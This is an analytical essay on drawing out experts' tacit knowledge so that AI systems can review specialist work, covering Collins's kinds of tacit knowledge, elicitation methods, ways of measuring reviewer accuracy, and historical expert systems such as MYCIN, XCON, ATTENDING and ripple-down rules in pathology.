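# Capturing tacit expert knowledge so that AI systems can review specialist work

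## What experts know but have not written down, and what a reviewer needs

Reviewers examine finished or proposed work to find its faults and decide whether to accept it. Software engineers review each other's code before it goes into use, and compliance staff review business decisions. Much of the knowledge reviewers rely on is tacit, meaning that people use it to do or judge work but have not put it into words, and sometimes cannot. Since the 1970s, researchers and companies have tried to draw this knowledge out of experts and put it in a form that programs can use. These programs are now mostly language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts with text, code and judgements. Researchers and companies hope that such a system could review specialist work about as well as the specialist does.

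An engineer reviewing a colleague's proposed change might comment that an unused value must never be deleted because stored data depends on it. To an outsider, deleting it looks like sensible cleanup, since the team has marked the value "deprecated", meaning that nobody should use it any more. But programs often save a short code in place of a value's full name, and if someone removes the value from the list, the program can no longer interpret that code in old records. Meta (2026) described dozens of such values in one of its data-processing systems. Its engineers knew the rule against deleting them but had not written it down, so the company's AI coding tools had no access to it.

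### Unsaid, withheld or hard to say

The best-known slogan about tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote it in the 1960s. His example was that we can pick out a face we know among a million but usually cannot say how. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out, the slogan leaves open whether we cannot tell now, cannot tell all of it at once, or cannot ever tell. The difference matters to anyone trying to capture expertise. The engineer who knows about the stored data can explain it in ten seconds once asked, but someone who tries to describe a friend's face well enough for a stranger to find it in a crowd will probably fail.

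Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Either somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls this kind of oversight "mismatched saliences". The warning about stored data is a good example, since the engineer has no reason to mention it until a newcomer proposes the deletion.

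Collins encountered the problem in the 1970s, in British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes one obstacle, a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied that group's arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, though they may not have known that its length mattered.

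*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the wire. The objection matters in practice because an interviewer could have questioned those scientists at length without learning about the wire, while somebody who measured the machines might have found it.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects on different grounds, arguing that a secret is explicit to whoever holds it and that everyone else is simply ignorant of it. A better name is private knowledge, which somebody could state but which stays inside a person, team or company. Collins finds it the least interesting kind in theory. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, gives it more attention, which seems right for building a reviewer, because private knowledge is the easiest kind to obtain if its owners will share it. Sometimes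 they would need to share very little. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses. Collins (2000), in *Tacit knowledge, trust, and the Q of sapphire*, blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge and suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would help others reproduce findings.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the nature of the human body and brain. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi wrote that a cyclist stays upright by steering along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. No human can ride by following this formula, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might. Reviewing code isn't a physical skill, so this kind of knowledge probably matters least here, although some of an expert's instant recognition may be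 somatic.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgements that shift with the context. The physician Stephen Henry, reviewing Collins's book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, gives the example of a decision procedure for diagnosing a rash. Using it depends on a doctor who can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and on a patient who thought the problem bad enough to come in. Collins's example of a master baker is more relevant to review, because accepting or rejecting finished work also requires judging how much imperfection is tolerable. He argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not that judgement.

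Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it, knowing that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne list the grounds for this judgement: an unfamiliar journal, an unknown author, a circular pattern of citations, something about the style, and a line of attack on relativity that the field had long since stopped taking seriously. A program could check some of these, for instance by computing an index of self-citation, but somebody would still have to decide how much self-citation is too much.

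Scholars disagree about whether this kind of knowledge must stay tacit. Collins says only that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". Taber replies that if people can detect the cues they use to judge what suits a situation, then in principle someone could write those cues down and program a machine with them. Training a model offers a way around this dispute, because the model may learn a pattern from thousands of accepted and rejected items without anyone stating it.

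Collins and Thorne grant that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society. But they object that experts decide what to take seriously largely by talking in small closed groups, while language models learn from what people write. A more capable model would still lack access to those conversations, but better records might provide it. Collins and Thorne count e-mail and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. Inside a company, much of that conversation already exists as text, which a model could read if the company allowed it.

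It is hard to establish how much of an expert's knowledge is of each kind, because all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. Henry has a little evidence from a study in which he and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then played the recordings back to doctors and patients and asked what they had been thinking. Henry judged that most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had merely failed to notice at the time. That is encouraging, but the study could only include knowledge that people managed to put into words.

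### Where the knowledge can come from

Elicitation, which means drawing knowledge out of an expert, can use four sources: the expert's own account, the expert's corrections, past decisions, and traces in documents or code.

Experts can give their own account through interviews, thinking aloud (talking through a task while doing it) and cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying decisions and judgements that an observer cannot see. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, identified more than 100 such methods. They complained that people misapply them because the usual classifications sort them by procedure instead of by what they yield. Militello (2026) describes a suite of methods, first published in 1998, for practitioners who have never studied cognitive psychology.

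*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a typical session, which starts with the expert's most recent problem. The expert explains what the goals were and what he or she did, step by step. The interviewer turns this into a timeline, and the expert corrects it. They then go through it again, and for each entry the interviewer asks what information the judgement needed, where it came from, and how the expert knew it could be trusted. The interviewer also asks about a time when the expert's judgement disagreed with the equipment, or when the expert noticed something that others had missed. These questions are about specific incidents, which people can often recall even when they cannot state a rule.

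One of Hoffman's weather forecasters predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on the downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., no pilot would take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that such a rule would be unlikely to appear in a formal operating procedure, however well it worked.

Structured questioning draws out more of what experts know, but not all of it. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), surgeons described 44% of the steps of an emergency airway operation unprompted and 66% under structured questioning. A newer method pairs the expert with a skilled questioner and turns their recorded conversation into training data for a language model. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports that AI judges gave reasoning from such dialogues a mean score of 4.80 for naturalness, against 1.30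 for what the same expert wrote alone, though the solo writing contained more information. The evidence for this method is thin because Zou and Xu were themselves the expert and questioner, and they compared 20 samples of each kind.

Experts need to recall less when they correct a person's or a program's work, because they only have to look at it and say what is wrong. This suits knowledge that comes to mind only when something violates it. *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design* (Son, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 123 pieces of tacit knowledge collected from ten professional designers, including the sense that a composition is unnatural in its context. A designer may have no rule for this but still be able to point to the element that is wrong. However, a single correction doesn't show how far it applies beyond that case.

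An organisation may have records of thousands of past decisions, such as changes accepted or refused, diagnoses made and requests approved, and using them takes no extra time from the expert. The records usually give the verdict without the reason, and they include old mistakes along with good judgement. Some decisions are never recorded. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper, for example, would have written nothing down if Collins had not asked.

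Experts leave traces of what they know in the course of other work, such as a code comment or an odd workaround added after a failure. Meta had AI agents (language models that work in several steps and use tools) read every file in its system, and one standing question for them was what knowledge was buried in code comments. The company says this question produced the deepest findings. Hoffman recommends starting with documents, since it makes no sense to spend an expert's time on "What is limestone?" He also warns that documents leave out a lot, partly because skilled people depart from official procedure to get their work done and do not advertise it.

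Once captured, the knowledge must be encoded in a form that a program can use. Rules link a condition to a conclusion, as in the rule-based expert systems that began in the 1970s. A guidance file is a text file of facts, rules or procedures that an AI system reads before or during a task. A checklist turns an expert's standards into separate questions, and a rubric lists criteria, often weighted, for scoring the work. Examples are earlier cases with the expert's verdicts, which a model can imitate or compare with new work. Trained weights are numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model's verdicts resemble the expert's. People cannot simply read the knowledge back out of these weights.

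### Judging work without doing it

A reviewer does not need every skill that went into the work. Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans call one form of this ability to judge without doing "technical connoisseurship". *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their scheme, gives the example of an architect who has never laid a tile but can recommend tiles from experience of the conventions of judgement. Technical connoisseurship relies on what Collins terms interactional expertise, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Defending Expertise* explains as fluency in a community's spoken discourse without taking part in its practical work. Physics World reports his view that managers and peer reviewers depend on interactional expertise whenever they must make decisions in areas where they have no training.

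If that is right, it is good news for AI review, because a language model learns about any trade largely through language. But *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans, rejects the idea that interactional expertise is what matters in peer review, and insists that calculating, analysing data and getting equipment to work are central to science. The reading notes put peer review under a separate heading, as judgement by people whose expertise equals or exceeds that of the person they judge. The expertise a reviewer needs probably depends on the fault. Someone who knows how the team talks about its system can catch a breach of convention, but catching a subtle error in a calculation may require someone who can do the calculation.

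Reviewing is also harder than doing in one respect, because reviewers have to deal with whatever other people send in. An engineer who has never heard about the stored data is safe as long as no task touches the deprecated values, but a reviewer may be sent work that does. Reviewers must also decide how much a fault matters. This decision is central to *Encoding Team Standards* (Garg, 2026), which describes how to turn a software team's standards into instructions for an AI. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, interviews senior colleagues with questions such as what triggers an immediate rejection, then sorts the answers into breaking issues, important findings and suggestions. He argues that this sorting encodes the team's judgement as well as its knowledge.

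### What "expert level" would mean

Hoffman describes an expert as someone whose peers regard them highly, whose judgements are unusually accurate and reliable, and who can handle rare or tough cases. Reputation and accuracy are different tests, and he advises using more than one measure to decide who is an expert. An AI reviewer should also be judged by more than one measure, and saying that it performs at expert level means little without naming the measures used.

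A reviewer's recall is the share of real faults it finds. Its precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, and the rest are false positives. Missing knowledge can lower both. A reviewer that does not know about the stored data will approve the harmful deletion, which lowers recall, and may tell another engineer to remove the unused values, which lowers precision.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and an AI reviewer finds 50 of the faulty ones. Its recall is 50%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound changes, it raises 45 false alarms, so 50 of its 95 reports are correct and its precision is about 53%. If it wrongly flags only 1%, it raises 9 false alarms and its precision rises to 50/59, or about 85%. The table adds two variations.

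| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Recall | Sound changes wrongly flagged | Reports to read | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 59 | 9 | 85% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 145 | 45 | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 59 | 49 | 17% |

If a reviewer finds every fault but also flags 5% of sound work, only 69% of its reports are correct, well below the figure for the reviewer that misses half the faults but rarely flags sound work. Reports also become less reliable as a team gets more careful, because there are fewer faults to find. With 20 faulty changes instead of 100, the same reviewer is wrong about five times out of six.

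If an expert needs ten minutes to check each report, the 45 false alarms take her seven and a half hours and the 9 take an hour and a half. At 53% precision, nearly half the reports are false alarms, so she has good reason to start skimming. She will then dismiss some real faults too, and the share of faults that actually get fixed will drop below the reviewer's 50% recall. Garg warns from experience, without measurements, that overly prescriptive instructions produce false positives on edge cases, and that automatic checks must be predictable enough to avoid them. The expert also can't assume that changes without a report are sound. Of those 905, 50 are faulty, about one in eighteen, compared with one in ten among all the changes.

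Both measures require someone to know which changes are faulty. Often the only authority on that is an expert's verdict, so the natural measure is how often a reviewer agrees with experts. The raw agreement rate can be very misleading. In the example, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with a perfectly accurate expert on 900 of 1,000 changes, or 90%, while one that finds 50 faults and raises 45 false alarms agrees on 905. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance. On the most common such measure, Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewer that approves everything scores 0, and the other scores about 0.46.

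Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any reviewer can match them. If two experts give the same verdict on 80 changes out of 100, a reviewer must disagree with at least one of them on each of the other 20, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 90%. A fair target for an AI reviewer is to agree with the experts about as often as they agree with each other. Measuring that requires two experts to judge the same work, which teams seldom have occasion to arrange. On one of Garg's projects, two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security concern "critical", and nobody had noticed because each reviewed different changes.

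## Interviewing experts: medical and industrial expert systems

In the late 1970s, researchers at Stanford asked eight specialists to judge the same hundred prescriptions for meningitis. The specialists did not know that ten of the prescriptions came from MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists). Knowledge engineers, who wrote the rules, went through cases with a specialist, asked what each decision depended on, and turned the answers into statements of the form "if these things are true, conclude that". MYCIN ended up with roughly 500 of these rules. Besides interviews, the team used published case series and the records of hundreds of patients at three hospitals.

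### One rule and one chain of reasoning

A well-known MYCIN rule identifies *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria common in the gut. If an organism is Gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, the rule assigns a certainty factor of 0.6 to the conclusion that it is *Bacteroides*. Certainty factors range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A specialist chose the 0.6 by judging how strongly the findings supported the conclusion, rather than calculating it from patient counts.

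MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend drugs, it first had to identify the organisms that needed treatment, so it tried every rule that could establish an organism's identity. The *Bacteroides* rule required the organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen. If no other rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* contains the instructions that a 1978 version gave users for answering these prompts.

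Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about oxygen. MYCIN used the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's strength, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with strength 0.4, it adds 40% of the gap between 0.48 and 1, and the total rises to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. MYCIN then considered drugs that usually work against *Bacteroides*. A separate procedure made the final choice among drugs, because comparing many possible combinations did not fit the if-then format.

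A specialist could read such a rule and point out any errors, a big advantage over trained weights. But a person still had to look through the microscope and decide whether the organism was rod-shaped.

### What the eight specialists decided

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases, which a physician unfamiliar with its rules for meningitis had picked from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The eight people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as the tenth prescription for each case.

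The eight judges came from other institutions and had published on treating meningitis. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. Each judge first wrote their own prescription, then rated each of the ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
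|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Yu and colleagues report a significance test showing that the judges did not rate all ten prescribers equally, which is unsurprising because the prescribers included a student. The test doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, so it is safer to conclude that it did about as well as they did on these ten cases.

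The judges disagreed so much that 65% was not a poor score for an expert. In three cases, the dispute was over whether to hedge by adding a second drug. In one of them, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. In the other two cases, MYCIN again prescribed penicillin alone, but most judges wanted two drugs, so it also failed to win a majority.

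The doctors who had treated the patients hedged the most. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. They never missed a treatable cause, but they resemble a reviewer who gets high recall by flagging nearly everything.

The human prescribers missed a treatable cause seven times in total, five of them in a single case of tuberculosis. One clue in that case was that the patient had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to hospital. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's success partly to its thoroughness, since it always checked for rare diseases, which a doctor might not think of. Even so, MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

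### XCON and the cost of keeping rules correct

XCON went into routine use at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose components individually, so some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), employees called technical editors used to examine the orders, pick out the incompatible combinations and write assembly instructions. They could not keep up, and several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed.

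John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he built XCON, then called R1, at Carnegie-Mellon University. An engineer at Digital had already divided the task into smaller steps. After the engineer explained them over several days and handed over two manuals, McDermott could build a prototype of about 250 rules that handled simple orders. To extend the prototype, he gave it harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. When an expert spotted a mistake, discussing it with McDermott usually produced several rules, because the mistake reminded the expert of related situations. This method, elicitation by correction, later became the main one for programs that interpret pathology results.

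McDermott guessed that the prototype held about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, and he observed that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He came to think that experts could supply this knowledge only when a mistake showed them what was missing. They could also be quite wrong about how much they had already told him. For two parts of the job, the experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had nothing to add, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures and later had to replace them with rules.

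| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Delivered for testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is developing a replacement |

The formal test in late 1979 used the 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first configuration, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 orders were right. Most of the mistakes were in details that human configurers did not normally work out. Digital expected the program to get 90% of orders right soon, but between May and December 1980, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott says the causes split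 fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, orders entered incorrectly, and confusion by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, errors or gaps in R1's own knowledge caused problems in roughly a quarter of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny part of what customers might ask for.

The 95–98% accuracy often cited for XCON describes a later period. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, gives that figure alongside a count of 80,000 orders by 1986. Neither McDermott nor Polit reports such a figure.

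One complaint concerned incomplete orders rather than wrong rules. About 20% of orders arrived with parts missing, and R1 added them, as its builders had always intended. But the plants assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use R1's diagrams for those orders. The plant staff knew this, but McDermott heard about it only in July 1980, six months after R1 had gone into regular use. It was the same kind of oversight as the unmentioned warning about stored data.

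Digital then had to keep the rules correct while its products changed. Wright (1993) cites a company estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the program changed each year. At 50%, about sixty of the 6,200 rules would change each week. One later rule, which the University of Auckland reproduces in approximate English, begins by excluding five named computer models. Presumably somebody had to reconsider such exclusions whenever Digital launched a new machine. In 1980, the company had set up a group of 12 people to look after the program. Polit says they needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves.

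### ATTENDING, a program that criticised plans

XCON checked an order by working out the full system configuration, which revealed what was missing. McDermott had expected to need rules to reject bad arrangements after they were proposed, but he never did, because the program could choose correctly at each step. That approach works when a task has an answer that everyone accepts, but the MYCIN trial showed that medical tasks can be far from having one.

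Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, took a different approach with ATTENDING, which he described in *A Critiquing Approach to Expert Computer Advice* (1984). An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the proposed anaesthetic, including how to put the patient to sleep and keep the airway open. ATTENDING produced a few paragraphs about the risks and benefits of that plan and any alternatives worth considering. Miller thought this suited a field in which competent doctors legitimately do things differently. It also left the decision with the anaesthetist.

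ATTENDING's design required more encoded knowledge than a program that only recommends. MYCIN needed only enough knowledge to reach one good prescription. Using it to review doctors by comparing their prescriptions with its own would have flagged every sensible alternative as a fault. The human judges in the MYCIN trial avoided this because they had a category for "acceptable alternative". To make the same distinction, ATTENDING needed encoded knowledge of the reasonable options at each step of an anaesthetic, the risks and benefits of each, and how the patient's other illnesses changed them.

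The program also needed to account for how serious each risk was, because risks conflict. In a patient with asthma who has recently eaten, getting a tube into the windpipe quickly protects the lungs from vomit, but doing it before the anaesthesia is deep enough can provoke a spasm of the airways. The rule "intubate quickly after a recent meal" is correct but isn't enough to criticise a slower plan. Miller graded risks roughly and had the program compare the plan's risks with those of the alternatives, so that it could accept a plan it would not have chosen. An interviewer who wants to build a reviewer like this has to ask what the expert would do, and also what else the expert would have tolerated and why.

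### Feigenbaum's bottleneck and the Dreyfus objection

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who popularised the term "knowledge engineering", argued that an expert system's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains and much less from its reasoning methods. If so, progress depends on how fast people can get knowledge out of specialists and into programs. He called this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It was slow because the knowledge engineer had to learn the subject, the specialist had to put into words what they did without thinking, and both had to check how each new rule affected the others.

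XCON's history suggests that the first round of interviews is less of a bottleneck than the work that follows. McDermott had 750 rules working after less than one person-year, which is at least three rules per working day. Keeping the program correct then occupied a whole department. The MYCIN team had proposed measuring how complete its rules were by counting the counterexamples that still forced a change, and by that measure XCON was never close to complete. McDermott worried that Digital's managers expected a finished program, whereas he thought experts are never finished while they are alive.

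The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, saw a more basic problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise what to do because a situation resembles many they have seen before. Experts who are asked for rules will offer some, perhaps remembered from training, but don't use them in their own work. A program that follows those rules would therefore be competent at best. Feigenbaum himself had reported something similar in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck. In that account, experts who are shown their own rule reply that it is true, but that anyone who has seen enough cases knows it isn't. The knowledge then threatens to break up into thousands of special cases.

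The Dreyfus brothers claimed that experts do not think by applying rules, and that a program built from rules cannot perform as well as an expert. MYCIN's results bear only on the second claim, since MYCIN could match the Stanford specialists whether or not they think by applying rules. It performed as well as they did on this task, which is evidence against that claim. Three of the five specialists would themselves have qualified as judges, so MYCIN was not compared with weak opponents.

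A defender of the objection can reasonably reply that everyone in the trial worked from written summaries, so a human had already examined the patient, noticed the findings and decided which ones to record. If expertise lies largely in noticing, the trial left most of it untested. Choosing antibiotics for a rare disease may also depend more on a complete memory and up-to-date reading than on long experience. But anyone who makes this reply accepts that rules can be enough once someone has described the case properly. That narrows the objection considerably, since many reviewers do receive the work as text. XCON is better evidence for the Dreyfus brothers, because its set of rules kept growing. But much of that growth came from new products and new duties, which a human expert would also have had to learn about.

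### Interviewing returns in 2026

Zou and Xu think expert interviewing failed to spread in the 1980s partly because the if-then format lost too much of what experts meant. Language models can learn from ordinary prose, so interviewers no longer have to translate experts' answers into rules. In Zou and Xu's BC Protocol, an expert discusses one of their own decisions aloud with a questioner who knows the field well enough to follow but not well enough to share the expert's assumptions. The conversation has no script, because they think choosing the right two people matters more than prescribing questions.

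The questioner listens for gaps in the reasoning and sometimes changes a condition that the expert has assumed but not stated. When the engineer says that nobody may delete the deprecated value, for example, the questioner might ask, "What if there were no old records?" The questioner also decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the point felt obvious. An editor then cuts the small talk from the transcript and divides it into pieces of reasoning, keeping the hesitations and changes of mind. Twenty pieces took about three hours of conversation.

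For comparison, the expert also wrote texts alone on the same 20 topics, all judgements about fiction, such as how to handle a plot or arrange the characters. Three language models scored each text from 1 to 5 on five qualities without being told how it had been produced. The dialogues' large lead was in naturalness, which the scoring instructions defined as visible trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. The editor had deliberately kept those features in the dialogues, so the result shows little more than that they read like conversations.

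The two methods scored almost the same on making unstated assumptions explicit, the measure that matters most for tacit knowledge (2.85 for dialogue and 2.88 for solo writing). The dialogues scored slightly higher for completeness of reasoning (2.91 against 2.63) and for exploring what would change under different conditions (1.50 against 1.20), but with 20 texts per method, differences of that size could easily be chance. Zou and Xu suggest that the judging models may have given the expert credit for assumptions contained in technical terms. They also point out that the questioner had no training in asking about altered conditions. Either explanation could be right, but so far nothing shows that the dialogues brought out more hidden knowledge.

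Zou and Xu did not train a model on the dialogues in this study. In early trials for a companion study, they found that small models trained on about a hundred such texts tended to answer in dialogue even when asked for prose. No model in the study accepted or rejected a piece of work, and fiction has no agreed list of faults from which to calculate recall or precision. The method would also be hard to maintain. Digital could find and rewrite an outdated rule, but knowledge in a model's weights can't be updated by changing a single rule, and a company whose products changed as fast as Digital's would need new conversations and new training every year. To find out whether the method helps with review, someone would have to train one model on the dialogues and another on the expert's own written explanations, then have both review the same unseen work, whose faults the expert had already marked.

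## Experts correcting a program case by case: pathology reports

In Sydney in the 1980s, the computer scientist Paul Compton helped maintain GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that commented on thyroid tests. A family doctor may not know what a patient's hormone levels mean together, so a pathologist adds a sentence or two of interpretation. GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 and produced about six thousand interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses and, like XCON, became hard to keep correct. Its maintainers could add only about two rules a day, according to Gaines and Compton in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*.

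Compton and his colleagues responded with ripple-down rules, a method in which experts review the program's comments on real patients instead of setting out what they know. If a comment is wrong, the expert says what makes this patient different from an earlier one. When the group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way, they needed about 550 simpler rules and could add ten an hour, probably partly because they already knew what the system contained.

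### Why experts' explanations made bad rules

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blamed the difficulty on how experts explain their decisions. They held that experts justify why a decision is correct, never report how they reached it, and change the justification with the context. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, writes that Compton's group had seen experts at the Garvan Institute look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, name a few features that accounted for it.

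If a colleague asks why a patient has an underactive thyroid rather than a healthy one, the pathologist might point to a raised hormone level. If the colleague asks why it isn't just the effect of some other illness, the pathologist will point to something else. Both answers are good, but neither is a general rule for diagnosing an underactive thyroid, and a knowledge engineer who records one as a general rule makes a mistake. This may be why Feigenbaum's experts did not fully believe their own rules.

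"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from maintaining one system. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* examines the broader theory behind that conclusion, that people form knowledge while dealing with a particular situation, and calls for an experiment to test whether ripple-down rules and similar tools are an effective response. The method's success in laboratories doesn't prove the conclusion, because the method would also work if a weaker claim were true, that experts' reasons are reliable for the case in front of them but much less reliable as general rules.

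### How a correction becomes a rule

In the original version of the method, each correction follows the same steps:

1. The program interprets a new patient's results and proposes a comment.
2. The expert accepts the comment, or rejects it and chooses the right one.
3. If the expert rejects it, the program finds the rule responsible and shows the earlier patient whose results prompted that rule.
4. The expert names one or more features that distinguish the new patient from the earlier one.
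5. The program attaches a new rule to the old one as an exception and stores the new patient with it.

From then on, the program tests the exception only when the old rule applies. If the exception applies too, its comment replaces the old rule's, so nobody has to edit or delete the old rule. The stored patients, known as cornerstone cases, also serve as regression tests, which the program reruns after a change to check that its earlier behaviour still holds.

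Gaines and Compton give a real example from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1. They identify the diagnoses only by number, so the comments below use plausible wording, not theirs. The example uses three measurements. T3 is a hormone made by the thyroid, and the free thyroxine index (FTI) estimates how much thyroxine, another thyroid hormone, is available to the body. The pituitary gland releases TSH to stimulate the thyroid, and TSH usually rises when the thyroid produces too little hormone.

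Patient 25 had low T3, a low FTI and high TSH, which suggests an underactive thyroid. Patient 41 had the same pattern, so the program gave the same diagnosis, but the expert rejected it. The two patients differed in three relevant ways: patient 41 was ill, lacked patient 25's "ovulatory" label, and had an extra flag for borderline TSH. The expert chose the illness as the reason for rejecting the diagnosis. A program can list such differences, but choosing among them takes a pathologist's knowledge, in this case that serious illness can disturb thyroid tests in people whose thyroid is healthy.

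A third, hypothetical patient has the same pattern and is not ill, but already takes thyroid hormone. The program reports an underactive thyroid, which her doctor already knows about because he or she prescribed the tablets. The useful comment is that her dose may be too low. The program shows the expert the case of patient 25, who took no thyroid hormone, and the expert selects that difference, which gives the program a second exception to its original rule.

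| Rule | When the program tests it | Condition | Comment | Stored patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 and FTI are low | TSH is high | Underactive thyroid | Patient 25 |
| 2 | Rule 1 applies | Patient is ill | Illness may be affecting the results; test again after recovery | Patient 41 |
| 3 | Rule 1 applies and rule 2 does not | Patient takes thyroid hormone | Dose may be too low | The third patient |

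In an ordinary set of rules, a new rule about thyroid tablets might interfere with any of the others. Here it can change the comment only for patients who would otherwise have received rule 1's comment. The expert could have edited rule 1 instead, but would have had to think about both the patients it covered and those covered by the rule above it.

Preston, Compton and colleagues acknowledge in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the protection is incomplete, because the program checks only stored cases. If rule 1 gave the right comment for a patient on thyroid tablets last year, nobody would have stored her case, and rule 3 would now change her comment without warning.

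Exceptions also spare experts from defining vague words precisely. Preston and colleagues give the example of a program that treats TSH above 6 as high. A reading of 6.5 may mean little if the patient's other results are also borderline. The expert can add an exception for readings between 6 and 8 in that situation, without changing what counts as "high" in other cases.

### PEIRS and the commercial systems

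The first hospital system built from scratch with ripple-down rules was PEIRS, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995. It covered many kinds of blood test besides thyroid tests. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, wrote its roughly 2,000 rules. About 200 were ready before PEIRS went into use, and the registrar added the rest while it was running, at a rate of eight or nine a week. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 or so daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when a new information system could not exchange cases and comments with it.

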